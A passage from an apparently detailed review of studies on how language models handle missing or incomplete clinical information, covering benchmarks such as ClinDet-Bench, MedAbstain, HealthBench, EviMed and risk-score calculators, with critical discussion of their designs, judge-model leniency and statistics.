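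The 81.6% partly repeats the finding that most mistakes were premature answers. By the published percentages, 102 of the 125 errors also fell on open cases, and a model that gives a definite verdict in an open case must have handled the missing items somehow, most obviously by assuming values for them. The written reasoning is better evidence of how the models went wrong.

In one example, a 46-year-old man has acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The Glasgow-Imrie score classifies the illness as severe if at least three of eight items are abnormal. The case includes four of them, all normal, and omits calcium, urea, albumin and the enzyme LDH. The score could be anywhere from 0 to 4, so the judgment is open. Gemini 3 Pro listed the four missing tests and noted that the illness would be severe only if at least three of them were abnormal. It then answered "Not met" because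 the results it had were normal.

GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake in a case about a newborn. The Apgar score gives up to two points for each of five signs, and a total of 7 or more is normal. The baby scored 2 each for colour, pulse and reflexes and 1 for breathing, which makes 7, but the case did not mention muscle tone. Muscle tone could only add points, so the total was normal either way. GPT-5.2 scored the four known signs correctly but replied "Unable to determine" because one component was missing.

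Watanabe and co-authors suggest that both kinds of error have the same cause: the models do not consider every possible value of the missing items and check whether the conclusion holds for each. They add that learning to predict likely text may bias models towards plausible completions. The baby case fits the first part of this explanation well. The pancreatitis case fits it less well, because Gemini 3 Pro did consider the possibility that would have changed its verdict but dismissed it as unlikely. It needed to recognise that an unlikely result could still matter and that a blood test would settle the question, which is a different problem from overlooking a gap.

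The researchers did not test whether training on likely text causes imputation. A simpler explanation may be that the models read the cases like doctors' notes, which often leave out normal findings. A reader who sees no mention of a stroke may reasonably assume the patient hasn't had one, and the paper reports that the models' most common error was to treat unmentioned findings as absent. A case that said "stroke history not known" would show whether a model could reason about the gap once it was sure there was one. The researchers also didn't give the cases to doctors, so although they reasoned that the rules allow a perfect score, we don't know how many busy doctors would achieve one.

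This also makes it hard to accept the paper's stronger claim that the reasoning is "fundamentally difficult" for current models. None of the three prompts told the model to work out the lowest and highest possible totals and compare them with the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro came close to doing so without being told. The researchers acknowledge that better prompts, worked examples or further training might improve the results.

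### Deleting the key fact from an exam question

Unlike clinical scores, most medical judgments have no points or threshold. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models on ordinary exam questions, using a benchmark called MedAbstain. They took about 1,000 questions from MedQA and another 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini identify the fact whose loss would make each question hardest to answer, then rewrite the question without it. They then added an option to abstain to both the original and rewritten questions.

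For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of MedQA questions on which each model abstained. The prompts for the last two columns also contained four worked examples.

| Model | Intact | Key fact cut | Intact, with examples | Key fact cut, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 7.4 |
| Phi-4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2 | 48.9 | 12.5 | 21.8 |
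| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.1 | 21.4 | 8.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 28.9 |

Without examples, removing the most important fact changed the models' behaviour only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on almost half of the questions with that fact removed, but also on 38% of the intact ones, so most of its abstentions reflected a general habit rather than a response to the missing fact. The prompt discouraged abstention by saying that one option was correct and asking for the model's "best effort" to select it, so the low rates may understate how often the models would abstain under a neutral instruction.

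Machcha and colleagues report that neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning made much difference overall, though some models in their table seem to be exceptions. With examples, Qwen3-8B abstained on 29% of cut questions and only 6% of intact ones, a much wider gap than without them. But the examples for cut questions came from a pool in which abstaining was sometimes the right answer, while in the pool for intact questions it never was. The model may have learned to spot missing facts, or it may only have copied how often the examples abstained.

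Removing a fact from a question does not always leave the answer open. Reviewers read 49 questions with a fact removed and judged that a clinician should abstain, ask for more information or order tests in 38 of them. They judged that a clinician could still answer the other 11 with confidence. The Qwen models abstained on 5 of the 38 (13%) and 2 of the 11 (18%). These samples are far too small to compare the two rates, but they give no sign that the models abstained more readily when it was warranted.

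The results for OpenAI's models need more caution. The paper's tables list an abstention rate of exactly zero for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two smaller models in every condition, including those with no option to abstain. Some of their accuracy figures are also identical across versions of the test where they should differ. The models may never have abstained, but a recording error could produce the same pattern.

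*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQAbstain, a benchmark that deletes the correct option from medical multiple-choice questions and adds "I abstain". This does not test whether a model notices missing facts about the patient. In one version, however, Cocchieri and colleagues hid the question itself, and the models still rarely abstained. Without a case to read, the models could not have been following the convention that unmentioned findings are normal. They usually chose an answer even though the benchmark presents abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences.

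## HealthBench: open conversations with part of the patient's message removed

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses 5,000 open conversations about health. A model reads a conversation and writes the next reply in its own words, whereas MediQ and ClinDet-Bench give it a list of answers to choose from, which patients rarely do. *Medmarks* (2026), which describes a suite of medical tests, reports that language models generated most of the conversations. Physicians then wrote a rubric for each one, a list of criteria with points attached. *TheraAgent* (2026), which used the benchmark to evaluate a treatment-planning system, reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries were involved.

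Another language model, called the judge, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. Criteria that describe mistakes carry negative points. The score for a reply is

(points for all criteria met, including negative ones) ÷ (total of the positive points).

Under a hypothetical rubric, a reply earns 7 points for asking about kidney disease and 3 for explaining how to take a drug, and loses 5 for stating a dose as certain. A reply that asks and explains scores 10 out of 10, while one that explains but doesn't ask, and states a dose as certain, scores −2 out of 10.

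Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. One is context seeking, which *Medmarks* defines as identifying when key information is missing and seeking the most informative context. Not every rubric criterion for these conversations tests context seeking, however. A reply can earn points for being accurate or complete without asking anything, so even a score for this theme alone is only a rough measure of how often a model asks.

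### What the published scores show

The overall scores reported for new models combine all seven themes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scores 58.3 out of 100 on the full benchmark and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scores 57.0 and 33.1. Both score 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses a small set of criteria that several physicians validated. Astra's 3.5-point gain over Sol on the hard set may come from asking more questions or from other improvements. OpenAI believes the benchmark is approaching a noise ceiling for the best models, so small differences between them may mean little.

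Longer replies tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI corrects for this by deducting 3.92 points on the hard set for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, with a matching bonus for shorter replies. Without this correction, a model that asks only one good question would probably score lower than one that writes a page of advice and ends with the same question.

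The choice of judge may also affect scores. *KMed-31B Technical Report* used GPT-5-mini as the judge and reports a score of 36.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the hard set, with no correction for length. OpenAI's own uncorrected figure is 31.1. The paper warns that its scores are not directly comparable with published ones, and the two groups may also have run the model with different settings. The paper reports 42.3 for Claude Opus 5.

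A few results come closer to measuring whether models ask. *MedPsy* (2026), which presents two small medical models, breaks down their scores on the hard set by five types of criteria. Both models did worst on instruction following and on context awareness, which includes seeking clarification. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, on 495 context-seeking questions. The summaries earned 35% of the available points, compared with 62% on emergency referrals. These points were for accuracy and completeness, so they don't measure whether the summaries asked for missing information.

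OpenAI makes a stronger claim about its own product in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The company asked physicians to write replies to health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models. The panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek needed context less often than both older models and the physicians who wrote replies. The comparison with physicians is useful because no other result so far includes one. But a physician asked to write a single reply may try harder to make it complete than one who can talk to the patient. The model may also still fail often, even if it fails less often than physicians.

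### Deleting half of the last message

Not all HealthBench conversations were designed to have missing information, so Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the latter half of the user's final message from 50 HealthBench Consensus conversations. He gave the shortened conversations to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Afrasyab is a physician and the study's only author. His company, Kinvectum AB, paid for the study, and he reports no ties to the companies whose models he tested.

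A judge model marked a reply as appropriate if it acknowledged that important information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty, or asked a clarifying question. It marked confident, definitive answers as failures. A model could therefore pass every case without asking a question, so the test measures whether models avoid overconfident answers more than whether they seek missing information.

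Afrasyab first used GPT-5.5 as the only judge. He later had all four models judge the same 200 replies, which let him score each model using only the three judges from other companies. The table shows the percentage of replies that counted as failures, with 95% intervals that allow for the small number of conversations.

| Model | GPT-5.5 as judge | Judges from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 (2 to 16) | 8 |
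| GPT-5.5 | 14 (7 to 26) | 30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16 (8 to 29) | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 (17 to 42) | 33 |

All four models replied appropriately to most of the shortened messages, a better result than in some of the multiple-choice tests, where models almost never abstained when they should have. Claude Opus 4.8 did best. The three replies that GPT-5.5 judged to be failures were a one-word rewrite, a polished version of a sentence the user had supplied, and an empty reply. None of them gave a confident clinical answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash did worst, but it is a smaller model than the others. Afrasyab had planned to test Gemini 3.1 Pro but ran out of free requests after 13 calls.

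The failures were partly due to the conversations. Afrasyab counted a reply as a failure unless more than half of the judges approved it. By that measure, no model failed in 26 of the 50 conversations, and all four models failed in three.

Afrasyab did not check how often the models hedged or asked questions when nothing was missing. He scored the intact conversations only against their ordinary rubrics, on which every model got at least 91%. A model that hedged in every reply would have had a perfect score on the shortened conversations, so the results don't show whether Claude Opus 4.8 was better at spotting gaps or just more cautious in general. ClinDet-Bench could separate the two because it included cases where the right response was a definite answer.

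The 50 conversations were the first in the file, not a random sample, and each model answered each one only once. After the original study, Afrasyab added the panel of four judges and most of the analysis that follows in response to review.

### Does a model favour its own replies?

GPT-5.5 ranked second when it judged itself and third when all four judges scored every model. One explanation is same-provider preference, where a judge favours replies from its own company's models. Another is that GPT-5.5 scores all models leniently.

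The published approval rates can separate the two. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved an average of 70% of them, a gap of 16 points. For replies from the other three models, GPT-5.5 approved about 83% and the other judges about 78%. So GPT-5.5 was about 5 points more lenient in general, and

(86 − 70) − (83 − 78) = 11 points

remain that general leniency does not explain. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

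Afrasyab also fitted a regression to all the votes, allowing for differences between the models and in how lenient the judges were. The odds of approval were about 1.4 times as high when the judge and the model came from the same company. To test whether this was chance, he repeated the analysis for each of the 24 ways of pairing the four judges with the four models. The true pairing produced the strongest effect, which would happen one time in 24 if company made no difference (p = 0.04). With only four judges, this test cannot produce a lower p-value. The effect for GPT-5.5 on its own was not statistically significant.

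Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, reached a different result with much more data. They ran 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations from HealthBench and used judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These judges also differed in leniency, but after the researchers corrected for this, self-preference was close to zero. The results may differ because the judges had different kinds of decisions to make. Flathers and colleagues used HealthBench's own criteria, many of which concern whether a reply contains a particular piece of advice. Afrasyab's judges had to decide whether the uncertainty in a reply was "appropriate", which is more subjective. His study also had only one model per company, so it can't distinguish a preference for a company from a preference for a familiar writing style.

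Whatever the cause, it was a problem in practice only when GPT-5.5 graded its own responses. With all four judges included, the ranking from best to worst was Claude, Grok, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and removing any one judge did not change the order.

### Two clinicians, two standards

Afrasyab compared the model judges with human raters, because judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. He and two independent clinicians rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or how the judges had voted. GPT-5.5 credited appropriate caution in 84% of these replies, Claude in 80%, Gemini in 72% and Grok in 66%, while the stricter clinician credited it in 52%.

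All four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician by a statistically significant margin. The other clinician credited 70% of replies; only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than that, and Grok was slightly stricter. The two clinicians disagreed about 13 of the 50 replies, and the 18-point gap between them is as wide as the gap between the most lenient and the strictest model. Whether the models are too lenient therefore depends a good deal on which clinician sets the standard. Afrasyab credited 54% and agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 replies, but his ratings do little to settle the question because he also designed the study.

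Adding more judges does not remove the leniency they share. All four judges approved 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of these and the other clinician rejected five. The stricter clinician rated nearly half of all the sampled replies too confident, compared with about a quarter for the judges on average. The failure rates in the table are probably too low for a hospital that takes the stricter view. The clinicians rated only 12 or 13 replies from each model, which is too few to show whether the ranking would change.

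*JADE* (2026), which tests a method for automatically grading professional work, also found mixed results on HealthBench's context-seeking conversations and attributes them to the subjectivity of deciding when to ask for clarification.

### Broken messages and natural omissions

Cutting a message in half doesn't always remove a fact that matters. Afrasyab himself checked the 33 shortened conversations that produced the 50 rated replies. In 24, the cut fell in the middle of a word. In 14, the question could still be answered from what was left. Seven were rewriting or administrative tasks, such as polishing a sentence, which may involve no clinical judgment. (These groups overlap.) A confident reply in such cases isn't necessarily premature, but the test could still count it as a failure.

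Afrasyab then looked only at clinical conversations that he considered open after the cut. Under the rule that more than half of the judges must approve, Claude failed 7% of these (compared with 10% of all 50 conversations), GPT-5.5 21% (32%), Grok 21% (26%) and Gemini 32% (34%). GPT-5.5's failure rate fell the most, so a good part of its poor result came from conversations where a confident answer may have been reasonable. The main pattern remained, but this check depends on his own view of which conversations were open.

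A reader needs no medical knowledge to see that a message cut off mid-word, such as one ending "Is doing only 1 line of coke s", is incomplete. The kidney patient's and the hospital manager's requests read as complete, so an adviser has to know which facts matter to notice that any are missing. A test built largely from visibly cut-off messages may therefore overstate how often models notice the gaps that real users leave.

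The ratings don't confirm this, but they are a poor test of it. The stricter clinician approved 42% of the 38 replies to messages cut mid-word and 83% of the 12 replies to messages that ended naturally. We would expect the reverse if broken messages were easier. But the raters could see the break too, and may have judged a model more harshly for ignoring it. Some of the naturally ending messages may also have been easier to answer safely. Afrasyab suggests removing one named clinical fact while keeping the message fluent, which is close to what Machcha and colleagues did with exam questions.

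In one of his examples, a woman six weeks after giving birth asks for a three-month plan for mild postnatal depression and says that she has good support and no harmful thoughts. The shortened message reads as if it were complete. GPT-5.5 wrote a full staged plan without mentioning that anything might be missing. A clinician would probably want to know whether she was breastfeeding, what medication she took and whether she had been depressed before.

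Models may also answer when information is obviously missing. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), which Afrasyab set out to extend, Gu, Fu and colleagues removed the images from 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that clinicians agreed required them. GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without them, compared with 20% expected from guessing. It might have used clues in the answer options or remembered published cases. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it often refused to answer. The scoring counted refusals as failures, though refusing was arguably the safest response.

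Gu and colleagues told the models to reply only with an option, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would ask for the image in conversation. When they replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", GPT-5's accuracy without the image rose by about 5 points, roughly the gain expected from guessing among four options instead of five. The models seem to have ruled out "Unknown" as a wrong answer rather than used it to indicate that the image was missing.

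### Should safety advice and a conditional answer count as failure?

In the cocaine case, Gemini identified the message as cut off, assumed the user was asking whether one line was safe, answered no, and gave advice on reducing harm. GPT-5.5, as judge, marked this as a failure because the answer rested on an assumption. Afrasyab acknowledges that a clinician might accept the response, and that his pass-or-fail criterion can penalise sensible safety advice combined with a conditional answer.

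He suggests that the two clinicians may have disagreed because they held different policies. One reasonable policy is to clarify before advising. Another is to give conditional safety information immediately while admitting uncertainty. If so, neither clinician made a mistake, and a test's failure rate can't be interpreted unless the test states which policy it uses.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), a study of how models sort urgent cases from others, used 453 HealthBench conversations about emergency care. In 180 of them, the need for emergency care was conditional. According to the study, one criterion for these cases requires a model to seek the missing risk factors before deciding, but HealthBench's appendix also accepts a reply that sets out the relevant scenarios. A reply such as "call an ambulance if you also have chest pain, otherwise see your doctor this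 week" would therefore be acceptable under the appendix but might fail the criterion.

The argument for accepting that reply is strongest when waiting is dangerous. A user with chest pain may not come back to answer a question, and with that reply they know what to do in either case. However, as with any conditional answer, the user may not know which condition applies, but chest pain is easy to recognise.

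It also helps to judge each part of a reply separately. Advice to get emergency help for chest pain after taking cocaine is right however the user's sentence was going to end, so it is determinable and should not count against the model. The answer "no" depends on the ending, because it fits if the user meant to ask whether one line was safe but not if they meant to ask whether it would still show up in a drug test. A conditional answer that names both readings should pass by the wording of Afrasyab's criterion, since it acknowledges that something is missing. Gemini's reply was based on only one reading, which is imputation even though the advice was cautious.

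Afrasyab proposes replacing the single verdict with separate marks for recognising the gap, asking a specific question, avoiding overconfidence, giving safe interim advice and responding to warning signs. Gemini would then get credit for noticing the break and for its safety advice, but the marks would also record that it answered an unfinished question. They would not show whether a clarifying question was worth asking, because the test ends with the model's reply and no user answers.

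## Decide, ask or defer: whether the questions models choose are useful

To test whether asking helps, Yang and Wu truthfully answered the model's question, then recorded whether the model diagnosed the patient and whether the diagnosis was right.

Yang and Wu took 50 cases covering 49 diseases from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic cases that lists each patient's symptoms, medical history and disease. They prepared four versions of each case, showing 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the recorded facts. For each of the 200 versions, the prompt gave the patient's age and sex, the facts shown in that version and a list of possible diseases. It did not indicate whether any facts were hidden, or how many. The model could decide on a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician.

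After choosing to ask, a model saw a list of the questions whose answers were still hidden. It picked one, received the answer from the patient's record, and then had to decide or defer without asking again. Yang and Wu withheld the list until the model chose to ask because showing it earlier would have revealed that information was missing.

### How often each model asked

The table gives the percentage of situations in which each model chose each action. The last column covers only the 50 situations where the model already had the full record.

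| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer | Ask with full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5 | 65.0 | 16.5 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0 | 33.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 2 |

In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two models chose different actions. In the most common split (45 situations), Qwen asked while the other two decided. Gemini decided in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the facts, and deferred in only three situations overall.

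Some of these differences may come from how the models were set up and prompted. Yang and Wu turned off GPT-5.6 Terra's step-by-step reasoning but left the other two models on their providers' defaults. They also told all three that they were working on a benchmark and not caring for a patient, which may have made them less likely to defer to a clinician. They report accuracy only for Qwen, so the results can't show whether Gemini was right to decide so readily. DDXPlus also doesn't give the correct action for each case, only the correct disease.

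Qwen asked in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the facts, and in 50% when it had the full record and there was nothing left to reveal. It may have failed to recognise that it had enough information, but it didn't know the record was complete, and the record contains only what DDXPlus includes. Some doubt was also reasonable, because in a separate run without the option to ask, Qwen diagnosed 44 of the 50 patients from their full records and got nine of those wrong. Still, four times as many facts reduced its asking by less than half, and the other two models almost never asked when they had the full records.

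### Chosen questions and random ones

Qwen asked in 130 situations, 105 of which had at least one hidden fact. For each of the 105, Yang and Wu compared what Qwen did after receiving the fact it chose with what it did after receiving a randomly drawn hidden fact. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Fact received | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
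| Chosen by Qwen | 46 | 25 | 34 |
| Drawn at random | 40 | 20 | 45 |

Qwen made a diagnosis in 67.6% of situations after receiving the fact it had asked for and in 57.1% after receiving a random one. Of the 11 extra diagnoses, six were right and five were wrong. Its diagnoses were correct about equally often, 65% of the time with chosen facts and 67% with random ones.

Even the increase in diagnoses is uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.95 to 20.0 percentage points, which just excludes zero. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two facts led to different actions, gives p = 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. That p-value implies 27 such pairs, 19 in which Qwen decided only after the chosen fact and 8 in which it decided only after the random one. Yang and Wu treat the result as inconclusive. For correct diagnoses, the interval runs from −2.9 to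 14.3 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful gain or a small loss.

In 24 of the 105 pairs, the randomly drawn fact was the same one Qwen chose. For the other 81, Yang and Wu ranked a correct diagnosis above deferring and deferring above a wrong diagnosis. Qwen's fact led to a better outcome than the random one in 16 pairs, a worse outcome in 16 and an equally good one in 49.

Whether six more correct diagnoses justify five more wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong one does. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1, deferring is worth 0 and a wrong diagnosis is worth −c. Letting Qwen choose the fact is then worth 6 − 5c more than drawing it at random, which is negative if c is more than 1.2. For a wrong diagnosis that sends a patient home with a dangerous illness, c is surely higher than that. More decisions are therefore not necessarily an improvement, though the numbers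 are too small to show that Qwen's choices were harmful.

An invented example shows how a question can make a model more willing to decide without telling it much. A model thinks a patient has disease A with a probability of 60% and disease B with a probability of 40%. It asks about a cough, which 90% of people with A have, but so do 80% of people with B. The patient says yes. The probability of A is now

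(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 63%.

The answer has barely changed the odds, but a model that treats "cough" as a sign of A may take it as confirmation. Questions that fit the model's leading diagnosis will often get a "yes" that adds this little. Asking about a symptom found in 90% of people with A and 10% of people with B would be much more useful, because a "yes" would raise the probability of A to 93% and a "no" would lower it to 14%. Yang and Wu did not test whether Qwen chose questions that fit its leading diagnosis but barely changed the odds. They conclude only that choosing potentially useful information and recognising when there is enough to decide seem to be separate abilities.

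The random facts were also a strong baseline. Each came from the patient's own record, so a random draw always corresponded to a question with an answer, whereas many of GPT-3.5's questions in MediQ had none. The comparison therefore leaves out the skill of thinking of questions that the patient can answer, which is part of asking well. Yang and Wu also drew only one random fact per situation, so another draw might have given a somewhat different result.

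### What Qwen lost by being able to ask

Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same 200 situations with only two options, to decide or to abstain.

| Options | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 |
| Decide, ask or defer | 78 | 30 | 92 |

When Qwen had the option to ask, it lost 43 of its correct diagnoses and gained 16 new ones. The net loss of 27 is statistically significant, but the drop from 32 wrong diagnoses to 30 is not. Yang and Wu call this a trade-off between safety and autonomy, and point out that 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses became correct diagnoses or deferrals. New mistakes in other cases offset most of that improvement.

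The design of the experiment accounts for some of the loss. In 25 situations, Qwen asked a question even though it had the full record, and the case ended there without a diagnosis. In a real conversation, the patient could reply that there was nothing more to add, and Qwen could then decide. Ending cases this way also makes the option to ask look safer than it was. With the full record, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two, but half of the cases ended with an unanswered question.

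In the 150 situations with facts missing, where a question ought to help, Qwen's wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28 when it could ask one question. The increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the option to ask made Qwen safer.

Qwen seemed to diagnose without asking mainly when cases were easy. By subtraction, 32 of the 37 diagnoses it made without asking were correct (86%), compared with 46 of the 71 it made after asking (65%). It often erred by diagnosing after a single answer when it could have deferred. It might have done better in a longer conversation, where it could have asked again.

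### How much of the record models uncover

In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long, Bao and Wei (2026) tested models on their benchmark, EviMed, which has 1,000 cases from five sources that range from exam questions and skin conditions to published reports of rare diseases. They used GPT-5-mini to split each case into single facts. The model has up to 16 turns, and at each one it can question a simulated patient, request a test or give its diagnosis.

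They measure how thoroughly a model gathers evidence with the Information Coverage Rate:

coverage = relevant facts the model uncovered ÷ all relevant facts in the case.

A model that uncovers 7 of 28 facts has a coverage of 25%. The table shows seven of the ten models, with their published results averaged over the five sources. "Full record" and "interactive" are the percentages of cases diagnosed correctly.

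| Model | Full record | Coverage | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0 | 43.9 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 70.8 | 56.1 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 50.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9 | 53.0 | 26.5 |
| Meditron3-8B | 37.9 | 29.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.1 | 46.9 | 16.9 |

Across all ten models, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points when the models had to gather the facts themselves. They made well over a third fewer correct diagnoses, although the paper describes the drop as approximately 20%.

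The models that reasoned best with the full record did not uncover the most information. GPT-5 uncovered less than Qwen2.5-3B, a far smaller model that could make little use of what it found. GPT-5-mini beat DeepSeek-v3.2 with the full record but uncovered much less and did worse in the interactive test. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained on clinical text, was slightly better than the original with the full record but only half as accurate when it had to ask for information. One pair of models isn't enough to show that medical training causes this.

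Low coverage isn't always a weakness. The facts counted as relevant come from splitting up the whole case description, and many may have no bearing on the diagnosis. An adviser that asks one decisive question and stops will be right despite low coverage. The exam-style cases average about 28 facts, and GPT-5 diagnosed 78% of these cases correctly after uncovering only 31% of the facts. But with the full record it got 97.5% of them right, and its accuracy on rare diseases was 75% rather than 37%, so the facts it didn't uncover often mattered to the diagnosis.

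Newer models show a similar mismatch. In *MedDialBench* (2026), a test with 85 simulated patients, DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest coverage of five models, at 83%, but diagnosed only 74% of the patients correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 73% coverage but diagnosed 91% correctly, and it took about 11 turns, compared with DeepSeek's 18. The five models' accuracy fell more when the simulated patient made things up (by 19 to 31 points) than when the patient withheld information (by 6 to 14 points).

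Coverage doesn't measure how many questions a model needed. *A benchmark for evaluating diagnostic questioning efficiency of LLMs in patient conversations* (Aperstein, 2026) presents Q4Dx, a test that does. It uses synthetic patients with 100%, 80% or 50% of their symptoms revealed, and conversations simulated with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers record the model's working diagnosis throughout the conversation. They measure how often the initial diagnosis is right, how many questions the model needs on average to reach the correct one, and how quickly it converges on it. These measures can distinguish a model that guessed correctly at the start from one that learned from its questions. But the researchers know when the model has reached the right diagnosis, whereas an adviser has to judge that for itself before it stops asking.

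### Recognising a gap when checking a diagnosis

Long and colleagues tried to improve coverage with a method called REFINE. Once the model stops asking, a separate step proposes a diagnosis and another checks whether the collected facts support it. If they don't, the checker lists what is missing and sends the model back to ask for it. With REFINE, GPT-5-mini's average coverage rose from 39.8% to 56.4% and its accuracy from 40.7% to 51.5%.

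They then had Qwen2.5-7B ask the questions and GPT-5-mini do the rest. Coverage rose to 63.9% and accuracy to 58.2%, slightly above what GPT-5 achieved without REFINE. With the roles reversed, accuracy was only 27.1%. GPT-5-mini could apparently identify useful missing facts when checking a diagnosis, but it often failed to ask for such facts when it ran the consultation itself. Some of the improvement may come simply from making the consultation continue.

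*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) examined this difference in GPT-5.5, using 181 cases and many of the same sources as EviMed. After three requests for information, GPT-5.5 diagnosed 33.1% of the patients correctly. Ling also showed it each complete case, without the diagnosis, and had it pick the most useful facts. A fresh session given the top three of these facts diagnosed 73.5% correctly.

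Wasted requests explain part of the gap. Only 58.7% of GPT-5.5's requests produced a new fact, while 25.3% repeated information it already had and 16.0% matched nothing in the record. But even when Ling cut the picked facts down to the number GPT-5.5 had obtained in each case, they led to the right diagnosis 63.0% of the time. In 120 of the cases, GPT-5.5 could instead choose from a menu of possible requests with the results hidden. It got 31.7% right, the same as when it wrote its own requests, so wording was not the main problem. In nearly two-thirds of the 181 cases, six requests did not get GPT-5.5 the fact it ranked first after seeing everything.

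This comparison sets a very high standard. Someone who has read the whole record knows which scan was abnormal, but a doctor ordering scans has to expect several to come back normal. Even a very good questioner might therefore fall short of the 73.5%. Ling uses it as an upper reference point and notes that no one could pick facts in hindsight in practice. It is unclear how much of the gap reflects poor judgment, because no doctors worked through the same cases without knowing the results.

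## Risk scores: asking when the list of needed facts is given

In Ling's cases, GPT-5.5 had to work out which facts to look for, and it often missed the most useful ones. A clinical score makes this easier because it lists the facts a doctor needs. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), a preprint by a single emergency physician, tested whether a language model that has such a list asks for the right facts.

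He generated 1,200 synthetic emergency patients, 200 for each of six calculators: HEART for chest pain, CURB-65 for pneumonia, qSOFA for suspected sepsis, PERC and Wells for a blood clot in the lung, and Cockcroft-Gault for kidney function, which affects many drug doses. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a note about each patient that left out a quarter to a third of the calculator's inputs on average. In half of the cases, the note did not give enough information to determine the patient's risk category.

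### How the code chooses a question

In Vera Zúñiga's main method, a language model reads the note but makes no decisions. It marks each input as present, absent or unknown, and copies the words from the note that support any claim. Code rejects a claim if the quotation isn't in the note. The code then works out which scores are still possible and asks, one at a time, about only the unknown inputs that could change the risk category.

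The HEART score gives up to two points each for the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 or more high. If the troponin result is missing and the other items add up to 2, the total could be 2 to 4, which could mean low or moderate risk, so the code requests the result. The code doesn't request it if the other items add up to 0 or 4, because the total would then be 0 to 2 (low risk) or 4 to 6 (moderate risk) whatever the troponin result.

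For the patient with 2 points, only a troponin result in the highest band would change the risk category, and one in ten synthetic patients had a result in that band. The code still requests the troponin result because, like the test in ClinDet-Bench, it doesn't take probability into account.

### Code, agent and shortcuts compared

Vera Zúñiga compared this method with three others. One asked about every missing input, and another used the same code but treated missing inputs as normal. The third was an agent, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the note and the list of inputs. At each turn it could ask a question, run the calculator, give its answer or say that the case could not be determined.

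A simulated clinician answered the questions from the hidden record. The "ideal" clinician always answered correctly, except that the troponin result was not ready in 10% of cases. The "noisy" one could not answer 10% of questions, answered 5% wrongly, and gave a quarter of its numerical answers as ranges.

In the table, Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes for every method except the agent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the ideal clinician and the second for the noisy one. Under-triage means putting a patient in a lower-risk category than the true one. All columns except questions per case show percentages.

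| Method | Correct category | Questions per case | Irrelevant questions | Answered too early | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything missing | 99.4, 87.0 | 1.78 | 48.1 | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Code asks only what matters | 99.4, 87.0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 99.6, 83.5 | 0.99 | 9.5 | 0.2, 2.7 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| Treat missing as normal | 91.2, 88.0 | 0.21 | 0 | 40.0, 38.7 | 8.5, 8.4 |

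With the ideal clinician, the agent was about as accurate as the code and asked only slightly more questions. It answered too early in two or three of the 1,200 cases. With the noisy clinician, it answered too early in about 32 cases and was less accurate than the code.

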